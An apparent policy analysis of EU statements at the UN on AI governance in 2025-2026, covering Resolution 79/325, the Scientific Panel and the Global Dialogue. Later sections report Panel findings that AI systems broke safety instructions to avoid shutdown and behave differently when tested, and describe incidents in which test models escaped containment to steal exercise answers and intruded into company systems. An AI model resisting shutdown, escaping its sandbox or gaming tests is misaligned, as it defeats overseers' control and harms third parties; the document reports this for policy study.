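The Compact left the details of the two new bodies to a later resolution. Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the negotiations, consulting delegations, writing the drafts and looking for wording that everyone could accept. This work took about seven months and gave Spain, an EU member, influence over structure and timing, but a co-facilitator who openly pushes its own side's demands soon loses the trust of other delegations.

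The talks began in January 2025. The first public document, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), compiles the points delegations raised in two consultations and cautions that these were not necessarily proposals for the resolution. Six more versions followed, including the final one.

| Version, 2025 | The Panel's task | Who chooses its members | Planned political result |
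|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assess opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; scan the horizon; give early warnings | Open nominations under a selection committee | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Assess opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Co-chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts | A committee of 20, half of them from governments' nominees and half the Secretary-General's choice | Declaration by the Assembly |
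| Second revision, 4 June | The same, in a "non-prescriptive" report | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees | Chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same | The same, with at most two members per nationality | Separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | The same, but without "due consideration" for governments' nominees and with a limit per employer instead of per nationality | Negotiated declaration |
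| Final text, 26 August | The same | "Due consideration" returns; limits by nationality and employer | "Common understandings" |

The most important change for frontier risk came early, in the description of the Panel's task. Delegations had discussed a panel that would study the capabilities of AI systems and give "early warnings" about fast-moving technology. The zero draft, as quoted in a response by the ICC (2025), a business organisation, dropped the warnings but kept "capabilities". The first revision dropped "capabilities" as well, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital diplomacy.

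The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities, so a panel explicitly mandated to assess them would have had reason to examine the most advanced models as a group. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford analysis published during the talks, also included capabilities among the subjects on which countries needed a common understanding.

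The deletion may reflect how UN negotiators work more than any hostility to research on frontier models. When they cannot agree, they often fall back on wording that their leaders have already accepted, and the Compact had described the Panel's work as "impact, risk and opportunity assessments", with no mention of capabilities. The shorter list also leaves the Panel free to study capabilities wherever they bear on risk.

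Later visible changes to the topics of the Global Dialogue favoured development and openness. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the first topic was the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the second was "capacity gaps". The safety topic had the same wording in the final resolution, but the capacity topic had grown from two words to about forty, with references to high-performance computing and access to AI applications. The third revision added open-source software, open data and open AI models. None of the five specific search terms appears in the second, third or fourth revision.

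Delegations also disagreed about who would control the Panel. Under the zero draft, 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General would have overseen all the Panel's work, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The second revision had the Assembly appoint every member. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, called that revision "a clear regression" because it gave more weight to governments and reduced the role of other participants. The Group of 77 and China, through which many developing countries negotiate, could not support the draft either, but it wanted more help for those countries and a leading role for states.

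Some safeguards for independence became stronger. The drafts first encouraged and later required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the third revision also barred UN employees from membership and allowed the Panel to form working groups and consult outside experts. The fourth revision, as published by the United Nations, dropped the special consideration for governments' nominees, but the final text restored it.

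The final resolution scaled back the Dialogue's political outcome. In July the co-facilitators still proposed that governments negotiate a declaration on priority areas for AI governance. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), instead asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, to consult governments and agree on "common understandings", which will feed into the 2027 review of the Compact. Frontier risk could be among the priority areas, but that would again need wide agreement.

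The President of the UN General Assembly submitted the final draft, according to the Assembly's catalogue. Unlike the American resolution of 2024, it therefore has no list of sponsors showing which EU members supported it.

### The limit to non-military AI

Resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 all exclude military AI. In 79/325, the exclusion became tighter over successive drafts. The second revision only recalled that the Compact's commitments lay in the non-military domain. The third stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth revision and the final text extend the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, restricting what these two new bodies may discuss.

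Global Partners Digital warned in June that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Frontier models are dual-use because the same model can help a hospital, a criminal or an army, and its developer cannot fully separate the knowledge useful to each.

Read literally, though, the limit still allows the texts to cover all four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. A terrorist who uses a commercial chatbot to plan a biological attack is not an armed force, and neither is a criminal who uses a model to write attack code or a company that loses control of its own system. Large-scale manipulation can also be wholly civilian. The exclusion applies most clearly when a state's armed forces develop or use the AI.

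A delegation could still use the limit to resist a discussion of weapons. It could argue that the matter belongs in a security body, because the Seoul ministers had linked chemical and biological misuse to a Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to keep such talks in separate forums. The limit therefore makes some frontier risks harder to raise in the Panel and the Dialogue, though it doesn't formally exclude them.

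### The EU's speech on 26 August 2025

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Spain and Costa Rica had led the talks. In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the initiative a milestone and took the consensus as evidence of broad international support.

The EU delegation, speaking for all 27 members including Spain, was less satisfied. In its speech at the adoption, it called the process "tougher than expected" and said it was not happy with everything in the text. It named two priorities, the Panel's independence and a Dialogue open to non-governmental participants.

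Diplomats usually praise a resolution they have just helped to adopt, so the admission is telling, especially since all 27 governments had agreed to it. Both priorities concern how the new bodies work. Neither specifies what the Panel should study or singles out frontier models or their dangers.

The drafts help explain the discontent. The first revision included an independent appointment committee, which was gone three weeks later, and the final text restored an advantage for governments' nominees that the July draft had removed. CSIS found a similar but wider division, in which many Western states wanted an expert-driven panel chosen on merit, while many developing countries emphasised sovereignty and states' right to shape the panel. CSIS called the outcome a "minimum common denominator".

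The EU's two stated priorities do not suggest that it regretted the loss of "capabilities" and "early warnings", or that it tried and failed to have frontier models named, though either is possible. The Code of Practice, with its list of severe risks, appeared only a week before the fourth revision, when a new subject would have been hard to introduce.

### Is the Panel an indirect route for frontier risk?

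The EU's insistence on the scientific panel's independence was plausibly a way of bringing systemic risk to the UN. A government that cannot get "loss of control" into a resolution might prefer to create a panel of scientists and let them write about it. The final mandate leaves the panel room to write about such risks.

The Panel's 40 members assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. They produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs at their discretion, so a brief on biological misuse, for instance, would need no new permission from the Assembly. Governments hear from the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year and give their views, but the resolution does not require them to approve the report's wording. The experts can therefore use wording that 193 governments would not have agreed on. They could also draw on the International AI Safety Report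 and its evidence on severe risks.

The AI Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula the UN's climate panel also uses. The AI Panel could report, for example, that certain models give novices substantial help with dangerous biology, and that some safeguards are easy to remove. It could also compare the effects of different rules, but it could not tell governments to require tests before release or set the level of risk at which a developer must stop.

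The EU's own law provides for a panel with a much more specific mandate. In June 2025, between the second and third revisions of the UN text, the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications for 60 places on the AI Act's scientific panel. Its members advise on systemic risks, the classification of general-purpose models and methods of evaluation, and they can alert the AI Office to emerging risks. The UN panel has no specific mandate on systemic risks and no power to issue such alerts, although EU officials had a ready example of a panel with both.

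UN officials' descriptions of the Panel kept some of its forward-looking purpose. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, the Secretary-General expected it to help countries "anticipate emerging challenges". In February 2026, diplomats, officials and experts met in New York to discuss the Panel's work. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants stressed that its value lay in clarifying risks, opportunities and trade-offs. They also identified a major gap in governance: countries had no shared definition of harm, safety thresholds or evaluation methods. The Panel is non-prescriptive, so it cannot choose a threshold for them, but it could compare existing methods and explain why experts disagree about them.

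The same participants expected the Panel to address many other issues. They raised Africa's small share of AI research, about 2%, and the poor performance of some models outside the rich countries where developers had trained them. The resolution also connects the Panel's work with capacity-building. The Panel produces one main report a year, which limits the space it can give frontier risk alongside jobs, languages, access to computing power and many other topics.

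The demand for independence is also too general to show why the EU made it. A government might want independent experts because it fears pressure from AI companies, distrusts other governments' nominees, or values good science. An EU proposal to include systemic risk among the Panel's themes would be much better evidence, but the public drafts do not show which delegations made which proposals. The EU raised independence again at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, where its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* asked for discussions to rest on a "credible, independent scientific baseline".

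The Panel probably gives concerns about frontier risk a way into the UN, whether or not the EU intended it to. The first test of that route came when the Panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Onmanorama, 2026). Any findings about frontier models are the work of the Panel's experts and cannot count as EU statements. The EU would count as raising the concern only if its diplomats then used such findings in speeches or negotiations.

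### The WSIS+20 review

The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, mainly to bring the internet and its benefits to more people. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December 2025, reviews the twenty years since. Four of its 127 paragraphs form the section on AI. They take note of the Compact's approach and the two new bodies. The rest of the section is about capacity-building, including access to open models and computing power, and a fellowship for government officials. Other parts of the document mention AI in connection with jobs and the energy use of data centres.

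The text reaches grade 3 only because its introduction repeats the Compact's sentence about new risks for humanity. Its call for "human oversight of technology" comes from the same passage and is just as general. By then the EU's Code of Practice had been public for five months.

More is known about what the EU asked for in this negotiation than in any of the others. The EU's written input described its efforts to close digital divides, including those of gender, age and region. The EU also sent three non-papers, informal documents in which a delegation explains its position. Barbotte's message from the EU delegation in New York, *EU input to the WSIS+20 Zero Draft*, introduced them as further detail on the EU's priorities. The non-papers, none of which was mainly about AI, covered human rights, the Internet Governance Forum (a yearly UN meeting on internet policy), and plans to align the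 WSIS process with the Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

The European Union's *EU Non-Paper on Digital Transformation and Human Rights for WSIS+20* (2025), dated two weeks after the Code's publication, raises a familiar concern about AI. It lists algorithmic bias among threats to rights, alongside internet shutdowns, mass surveillance, censorship and attacks on journalists, which is grade 4 wording. The EU also published, on its page *EU non-papers on the 20-year review of the World Summit*, a proposal for a sounding board through which people outside government could advise the diplomats in charge. The proposal was similar to the EU's demand for an open Dialogue in the talks on 79/325.

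In October 2025 the EU thanked the WSIS+20 co-facilitators for their "excellent work on the zero draft" (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2025), although it had been frankly dissatisfied in August. WSIS is an old process about access and internet governance, so the EU had reason to defend those subjects there and leave AI to the Panel and the Dialogue. Its choice of non-papers is better evidence of its priorities for WSIS than of its view of frontier models.

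Outsiders could follow the later drafting fairly closely. The UN published the December revision with its amendments marked, as Carvell (2025) notes in *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 Outcomes Document*. According to Afnic, the registry for French internet addresses, delegations challenged several dozen paragraphs and then a compromise version, until the Assembly's President stepped in. On AI, CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* describes a dispute over capacity-building. Some members wanted the fellowship and a survey of existing UN programmes, while others feared that these would duplicate existing work.

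## What the EU said at the UN, from May 2025 to July 2026

The EU's own speeches are a better guide to what European governments chose to raise than General Assembly texts, which show what 193 governments could accept together. EU representatives spoke about AI at the UN at least seven times between September 2025 and July 2026. They had also addressed the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main body for development policy, in May 2025, and the Assembly on 26 August, when they stressed the Panel's independence and an open Dialogue. The table begins in September 2025, after governments had settled the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. The grades follow the four-grade scale, on which grade 2 requires a mention of frontier models or their typical dangers, and grade 3 requires only general language about safety or risk.

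| Date | Speaker and occasion | Grade | Telling phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | António Costa, President of the European Council, in the Security Council | 3 | "before the tipping points become irreversible" |
| 25 September 2025 | Baiba Braže, Latvia's foreign minister, at the launch of the Dialogue | 3, barely | "a clear commitment to a human-centric vision" |
| 8 April 2026, and later that month | EU representatives at consultations in New York and Geneva | 3 | "how AI can serve the public interest" |
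| 14 May 2026 | Daphné Barbotte, EU delegation in New York, at a thematic session | 3, close to 2 | "systemic and universal risks" |
| 19 June 2026 | Barbotte, in questions to the Panel's co-chairs | 3, close to 2 | "malicious use of AI by non-state actors" |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Roberto Viola, European Commission, at the Dialogue in Geneva | 2 | "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" |

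All of them except Costa spoke expressly on behalf of the EU and its member states, so 27 governments had agreed to the wording.

### Two speeches in September 2025

South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a debate on AI and international security in late September 2025. According to UN Transcripts' machine-made record, *Open debate of the Security Council*, Costa warned that people were using AI to spread disinformation, undermine trust in institutions and carry out cyberattacks. He considered autonomous weapons the most dangerous development because they could remove human accountability from life-and-death decisions.

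Cyberattacks are one of the typical frontier dangers, but Costa described present-day attacks and did not connect them with the most capable models. His passage on weapons was about who decides to fire. The speech therefore gets grade 3, despite its urgent tone.

Costa also presented the AI Act as a model for the world, saying that the EU was building "the world's first comprehensive regulatory framework" and wanted "the same ambition at international level". No other EU speaker in these months recommended the Act so directly. But the Act does not apply to AI systems that armed forces use only for military purposes, so it would not cover the weapons Costa had just described. Costa did not mention the Act's rules on systemic risk, which do address threats to public security and had applied to new models since the previous month.

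Other speakers in the debate were more specific. Guatemala's foreign minister suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that improves itself, copies itself without human help or assists in creating weapons of mass destruction. The foreign minister of Belarus repeated a warning by the country's president that self-teaching AI could doom humankind if it spiralled out of control. Neither country is a leading AI developer, and neither attended the Bletchley Park summit.

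Braže spoke in the same debate for Latvia alone. She mentioned vulnerabilities in "cyber and biosecurity" and called for effective measures to keep terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. On 25 September she spoke for all 27 EU members at the launch of the Global Dialogue. In that speech, published as the European Union's *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), she mentioned neither these vulnerabilities nor misuse by terrorists and criminals. She emphasised human rights, asked for experts from many disciplines on the Panel, and offered to share the EU's experience of governing AI "through the AI Act and policy measures". The speech is graded 3 only because she referred generally to the "opportunities, risks and impacts of AI on humanity".

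The contrast between her two speeches suggests that the common position was milder than what at least one member state would say alone. This is weak evidence, though, because the Security Council was discussing threats, while the launch was largely about how two new bodies would work.

### The consultations of April 2026 and the written submission

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue and spent the spring of 2026 asking governments what it should discuss. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarised their draft plan under four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gaps between countries, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and human rights.

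At the New York consultation on 8 April, the European Union proposed building the Dialogue around AI in the public interest. By this it meant progress on the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, narrower digital divides and stronger protection of human rights. Safety was one of a long list of further topics, between accountability and accessibility, and the delegation's only example of a safety issue was information integrity. The delegation also said the Dialogue should specifically address the safety of children.

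In April, the EU delegation asked for a follow-up mechanism to track whether governments carried out what they had agreed, so that human rights commitments made in Geneva would lead to "measurable accountability at national level". Nothing in Resolution 79/325 is as demanding. The EU was therefore willing to ask other governments for something they might resist, in this case on human rights.

The EU also complained about the timetable. The co-chairs had planned overlapping sessions on interoperability (ways for different national AI rules to work together), which was part of the safety theme, and the EU asked why they had put one theme above the others. The objection was probably about scheduling, because by mid-May the EU was calling interoperability one of the Dialogue's main objectives.

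Later in April, an EU representative gave almost the same speech at a Geneva meeting organised by Switzerland and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The EU's text, *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, repeats the announcement made in New York that the EU would submit a written paper by the end of the month. The co-chairs were accepting submissions until 30 April.

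The EU's paper does not appear to be public. It could be the most informative document of the period, since a written submission can go into more detail than a short speech. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that also works on AI policy, published its own submission in June. The nearest public substitute for the EU's paper is the speech of 14 May, two weeks after the deadline, in which the delegation discussed all four themes.

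### "Systemic and universal risks": 14 May 2026

Barbotte delivered that speech in English, Spanish and French. Most of it was about languages, data, jobs, the environment, surveillance and help for developing countries. The European Union also wanted the Dialogue to treat responsible innovation "as an opportunity, not only as a risk to be managed". But the speech came closer to the EU's systemic-risk rules than any of the other six.

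Under the safety theme, Barbotte argued that countries should make their rules more compatible, "building on existing binding frameworks", to help prevent regulatory arbitrage, "especially with regards to systemic and universal risks". Regulatory arbitrage happens when a company moves its work to the country with the weakest rules. A biased hiring tool mostly harms people in the places where employers use it, but the developer of a highly capable model can release it from one country to users in all the others, so lax rules in one place expose everyone. That is a good reason to single out systemic risks when discussing arbitrage, and it is close to the thinking behind the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

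However, the sentence does not mention models, and the word "systemic" alone is not enough for a higher grade. The "binding frameworks" could include the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights as well as the AI Act. Barbotte went on to call for shared binding principles, "notably international human rights law". A diplomat who knew the Act might have heard an allusion to it, while others would have heard a general complaint about fragmented rules. The speech also uses the abbreviation GPAI, which in Brussels usually stands for general-purpose AI, but here it means the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

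Barbotte also asked for explicit attention to agentic AI "as an emerging governance frontier". Agentic AI systems plan and carry out tasks with software tools, often with little supervision. She said they posed new problems of "accountability, oversight, and control" that existing frameworks did not adequately address. Loss of control is one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so this remark brings the speech close to grade 2.

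The May speech stays at grade 3 because she raised agentic AI under capacity-building, and her remedy was to prepare public institutions to govern it. She presented the problem mainly as governments not being ready and gave developers no particular duty, whereas the Code requires them to check their own models for loss-of-control risk before release.

The EU was firmer about checking AI systems. Barbotte said, "Trust cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone", and asked for ways to assess systems independently, including shared audit methods and certification. Three months earlier, the EU had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which recommended "industry-led voluntary measures". The new position was much closer to EU law, which from August would allow the Commission to demand access to a model and evaluate it.

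Barbotte wanted the shared evaluation methods to cover "high-risk AI systems". In the AI Act, that term refers to particular uses of AI, and two months later EU lawmakers postponed the duties attached to them. If she meant the legal term, the EU was asking for checks on systems whose rules it was about to delay, but not on general-purpose AI models, whose rules already applied. She may equally have meant the everyday sense, which would include a dangerous frontier model.

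In the Spanish part of the speech, the EU listed the AI summits among existing initiatives and wanted the Dialogue to judge honestly which of them had worked. Barbotte did not mention the warnings about catastrophic harm and biological weapons that the EU had endorsed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. In French, she asked the co-chairs to analyse where international rules were still incomplete or inadequate and to propose an agenda for work before the 2027 Dialogue. Frontier models would obviously belong in such an analysis, but she gave no examples.

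### Questions to the Panel's co-chairs: 19 June 2026

Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, twelve days before the Panel published its preliminary report. The EU prepared about twenty questions for them, and two of them point in opposite directions.

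In one, the European Union said that many reports "focus exclusively on LLMs and AGI". LLMs are large language models, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The EU asked whether the Panel would give equal attention to non-language models, embodied AI such as robots, and industrial AI.

This question could be a polite request to spend less time on frontier risk. European companies are stronger in industrial machinery than in large language models, and the July speech in Geneva presented industrial AI and robotics as sources of European growth. The question could also reflect concern about severe risks from systems other than chatbots. The Bletchley Declaration had also covered narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. In another question, the EU asked which risks the Panel considered "most acute and underappreciated"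 in multilateral discussions, which gave two prominent experts an opportunity to discuss severe harm.

In response to another question, about the Panel's thematic briefs, the EU suggested nine subjects. Most, including children, education, the environment, the labour market and human rights due diligence, had come up in its earlier speeches. The seventh and eighth were cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI by non-state actors.

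The Seoul ministers had used the term "non-state actors" in their warning about chemical and biological weapons. The term stays within the mandate, which covers only non-military AI, so it was a sensible choice if the EU wanted the Panel to examine severe misuse without provoking an argument about that limit. The suggestion carries more weight than a warning in a speech because the EU was asking a UN body to do specific work. It falls short of grade 2 because malicious use ranges from ordinary fraud to biological attack, and the EU did not connect it with the most capable models.

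Groups had five minutes to speak before the microphone switched off. According to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU delegation read out all nine proposed briefs, including requests for work on cybersecurity and malicious use, and said a longer list of questions would follow in writing. It left its questions on language models and the most acute risks for that list, so diplomats in the hall did not hear it ask the Panel to look beyond language models.

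The EU spent much of its remaining time on the Panel's independence. It asked how the experts handled conflicts of interest, given that many had ties to technology companies, and how the Panel would report disagreements among its members. Uruguay, which spoke first and represented the Group of 77 and China, asked mainly about access to technology, finance and knowledge transfer.

### What the Panel reported on severe risks

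Ressa told the Assembly that the coming report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it. Ten of them come from EU countries, but all members serve in a personal capacity. Despite the need for agreement, the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is far more specific about severe risks than anything the EU had said at the UN that year. It mainly covers general-purpose AI, but also specialised systems in fields such as medicine and farming. The Panel warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

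The report covers all four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, with varying confidence. On loss of control, the Panel found that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a dangerous model might behave well until it is released. The Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as companies give them more freedom to act.

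The evidence on cyberattacks is the most concrete. In one test, an AI agent has to reproduce known security flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best models of early 2026 succeeded in 83.1% of them, compared with 22.6% for the best a year earlier. Developers of the Firefox browser had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026, after using such models to look for flaws, they fixed 423. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws and exploit them. The companies that built these models responded by limiting access to selected organisations.

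The Panel was more cautious about biological weapons. It cited studies showing that AI is steadily reducing the expertise someone needs to develop and use a dangerous biological agent. But it listed the subject among its evidence gaps, because scientists have a poor understanding of how large the risk is and what conditions could lead to a deliberate pandemic. It also considered the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse to be outside its mandate, which resolution 79/325 limits to non-military matters.

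The fourth risk in the Code is harmful manipulation. The Panel reported experiments in which further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. Most of this evidence appears in chapters on democracy and human rights, so a diplomat could cite it in a speech about rights or in one about systemic risk.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also took up the unresolved question of thresholds for severe risk, which ministers in Seoul had planned to define. Leading developers now restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, and there is no standard evaluation or outside verification. The Panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks on such matters among frontier developers, governments and scientists.

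EU law had little influence on the Panel's vocabulary. The experts used "systemic" for the dangers of many AI agents interacting and for chatbots that flatter their users, neither of which matches the Act's definition. They noted that providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, but not that providers of models with systemic risk already have to. The Panel might have been more likely to mention those rules if the EU had talked more about them at the UN.

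The Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures, and perhaps on sectors such as space and financial markets. The first two match EU suggestions. The examples don't include cybersecurity or malicious use, which the EU also suggested, but the list is open-ended. The EU made its proposal less than two weeks before publication, so the omission does not mean that the Panel rejected these topics.

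At the launch on 1 July, Bengio went further than the report's cautious wording. In a statement released by the United Nations, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

### Frontier AI in Viola's speech: Geneva, July 2026

Five days after the Panel published its report, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The EU's speaker was Viola, Director-General of the Commission department that contains the AI Office, who knew the regulation of frontier AI well.

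Viola used the term "frontier AI", saying in the text the European Union published that it now has abilities nobody could have imagined a few months or weeks earlier. The next sentences described opportunities, with examples from biotechnology: new proteins, new uses for existing drugs, and digital models of the human body for use before clinical trials. The Panel had just listed biotechnology among the fields in which AI could help novices do harm, but Viola mentioned only the benefits.

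Viola turned to the dangers later in the speech, starting with harm to children. AI can help run power grids, Viola then said, but people can also weaponise it "to probe them for weaknesses". This is close to the cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the Code covers. In the same paragraph, Viola went on to mention energy use, financial risks and the loss of income for artists and journalists.

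Near the end, Viola returned to frontier AI, saying that recent developments had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". Viola did not name the developments, but most likely meant the models that had begun to find large numbers of software flaws that spring, since governments would want early warning of such flaws and would need to prepare for attacks that cross borders. Here Viola treats frontier AI as a danger that countries must handle together, which raises the speech to grade 2. However, the term "frontier AI" occurs only twice in roughly 1,100 words, and Viola did not propose who should share what, or with whom.

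The account of EU law was much less specific. Viola described the AI Act as "uniform risk-based AI rules" that intervene only "where the risk is too high or unacceptable". That fits the parts of the Act that ban some uses of AI and regulate others as high-risk, but it leaves out the rules for general-purpose models. Viola was the Commission's most senior official for the subject, and he was speaking at the UN's first meeting devoted to AI governance, when the Commission was less than four weeks from gaining the power to enforce those rules with fines.

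Viola praised the Panel's findings as an important contribution but did not cite any of them, though this was the EU's first chance to use the Panel's evidence on severe risks in a speech of its own. The EU again insisted that the experts must work free of outside pressure.

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), later published an account of the week, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). It quotes Viola at length, including the passages on children and power grids, but omits both sentences on frontier AI. Whoever prepared it apparently did not consider them part of the EU's main message.

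### What the Dialogue's co-chairs kept

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more direct in Geneva. He set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. In UN Transcripts' *Thematic discussion 3*, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the session on safety the next day, recalled that Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. That is a more definite proposal than information-sharing and preparedness.

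Some of the EU's arguments from May also came up in that session. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, warned that developers might move to countries with weaker oversight. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wanted governments to agree on comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. A Japanese official described work with Southeast Asian countries to compare their guidelines for advanced AI models. Nothing suggests that these speakers took their ideas from the EU.

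According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) reproduces the four areas of emerging agreement identified in the co-chairs' summary: the promise of AI for development, weighed against its risks; the need to close gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power; human rights and the protection of children; and international cooperation.

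These four areas included many points the EU had made. It had asked for attention to children in every speech since April, and had also called for capacity-building, participation by groups outside government and interoperable rules. But other delegations shared most of these priorities, and Estonia, an EU member, was one of the two co-chairs, so the overlap is weak evidence of the EU's influence.

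Three of the four themes discussed at the Dialogue became areas of agreement, but "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" did not get its own area. It appears mainly through a reference to "interoperable approaches" under international cooperation. None of the four areas of agreement mentions frontier AI, agentic AI, systemic risk, regulatory arbitrage or independent checks, all of which EU speakers had raised in some form since May.

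Participants had certainly talked about the danger. The Global Network Initiative's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*

The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written by a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, notes that participants acknowledged a growing gap between AI capabilities and risk management. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, some civil society groups wanted the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The areas of agreement include no such ban, but they record only what the co-chairs thought participants broadly shared, so a concern could be widespread in Geneva and still be left out.

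### Avoidance or gradual introduction

The EU may have deliberately avoided the subject in these speeches. All 27 governments had approved the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm in October 2023, so such language was not new to them. Yet in seven speeches, no EU representative mentioned biological weapons or used the term "general-purpose AI". When EU speakers brought up the AI Act, they left out its rules for the most capable models. Viola's description of the Act is the best evidence that the avoidance was deliberate, because ignorance cannot explain the omission.

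The EU may instead have been introducing the subject gradually. In its common statement of September 2025, it mentioned risks only in passing. By May 2026 it was talking about the control of AI agents and questioning companies' self-assessments. In June it asked a UN body to study malicious use, and in July it raised frontier AI before the whole UN membership. A delegation trying to avoid the subject would not have taken these steps, each of which required the agreement of 27 governments.

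The rise of one grade across the speeches is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, because events could also have produced it. Frontier models became much better at finding software flaws in the spring of 2026, and a speaker in July could hardly have ignored that. The occasions also differed. The April meetings were partly about timetables, the May session was about substance, and the July speaker came from the Commission rather than the delegation in New York.

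Gradual introduction better explains how the EU treated frontier AI as a subject, since it said more about it in July than in September. But avoidance better explains its treatment of its own systemic-risk rules, because its speakers were no more specific about them in July than Costa had been in September. This assessment could change if the EU explained its rules for general-purpose models in the April submission, because its diplomats would then have raised in writing what they left out of their speeches.

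## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026

Two days after the Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, AI models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic also disclosed intrusions by its own models. In September the leaders of 20 countries, eight of them EU members, joined the President of the European Commission in a public appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The appeal was much more specific about the most capable models than any EU speaker had been at the UN that year.

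### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI had meant to keep its models off the internet during the tests, but they got past the barriers and entered Hugging Face, a French-American platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the exercise OpenAI had set them. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, dates the break-in to 9–13 July 2026 in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Several versions of Anthropic's model Claude, which were also supposed to have no internet access, entered a company's infrastructure without authorisation and tried to send out malicious code under false identities.

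About a week before the OpenAI incident, the UN's Scientific Panel had warned about loss of control based on laboratory tests. Now companies had suffered real intrusions. Barrot pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to secure their models better. He also thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident, since they knew only about those reported to them.

The incidents involved two of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, loss of control and cyber offence. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to an exercise, so the episode is stronger evidence that the company could not contain its models than that the models had their own goals. The distinction matters little to a company whose systems an AI model has entered. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, described the OpenAI incident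 as a clear sign that stricter standards were urgently needed.

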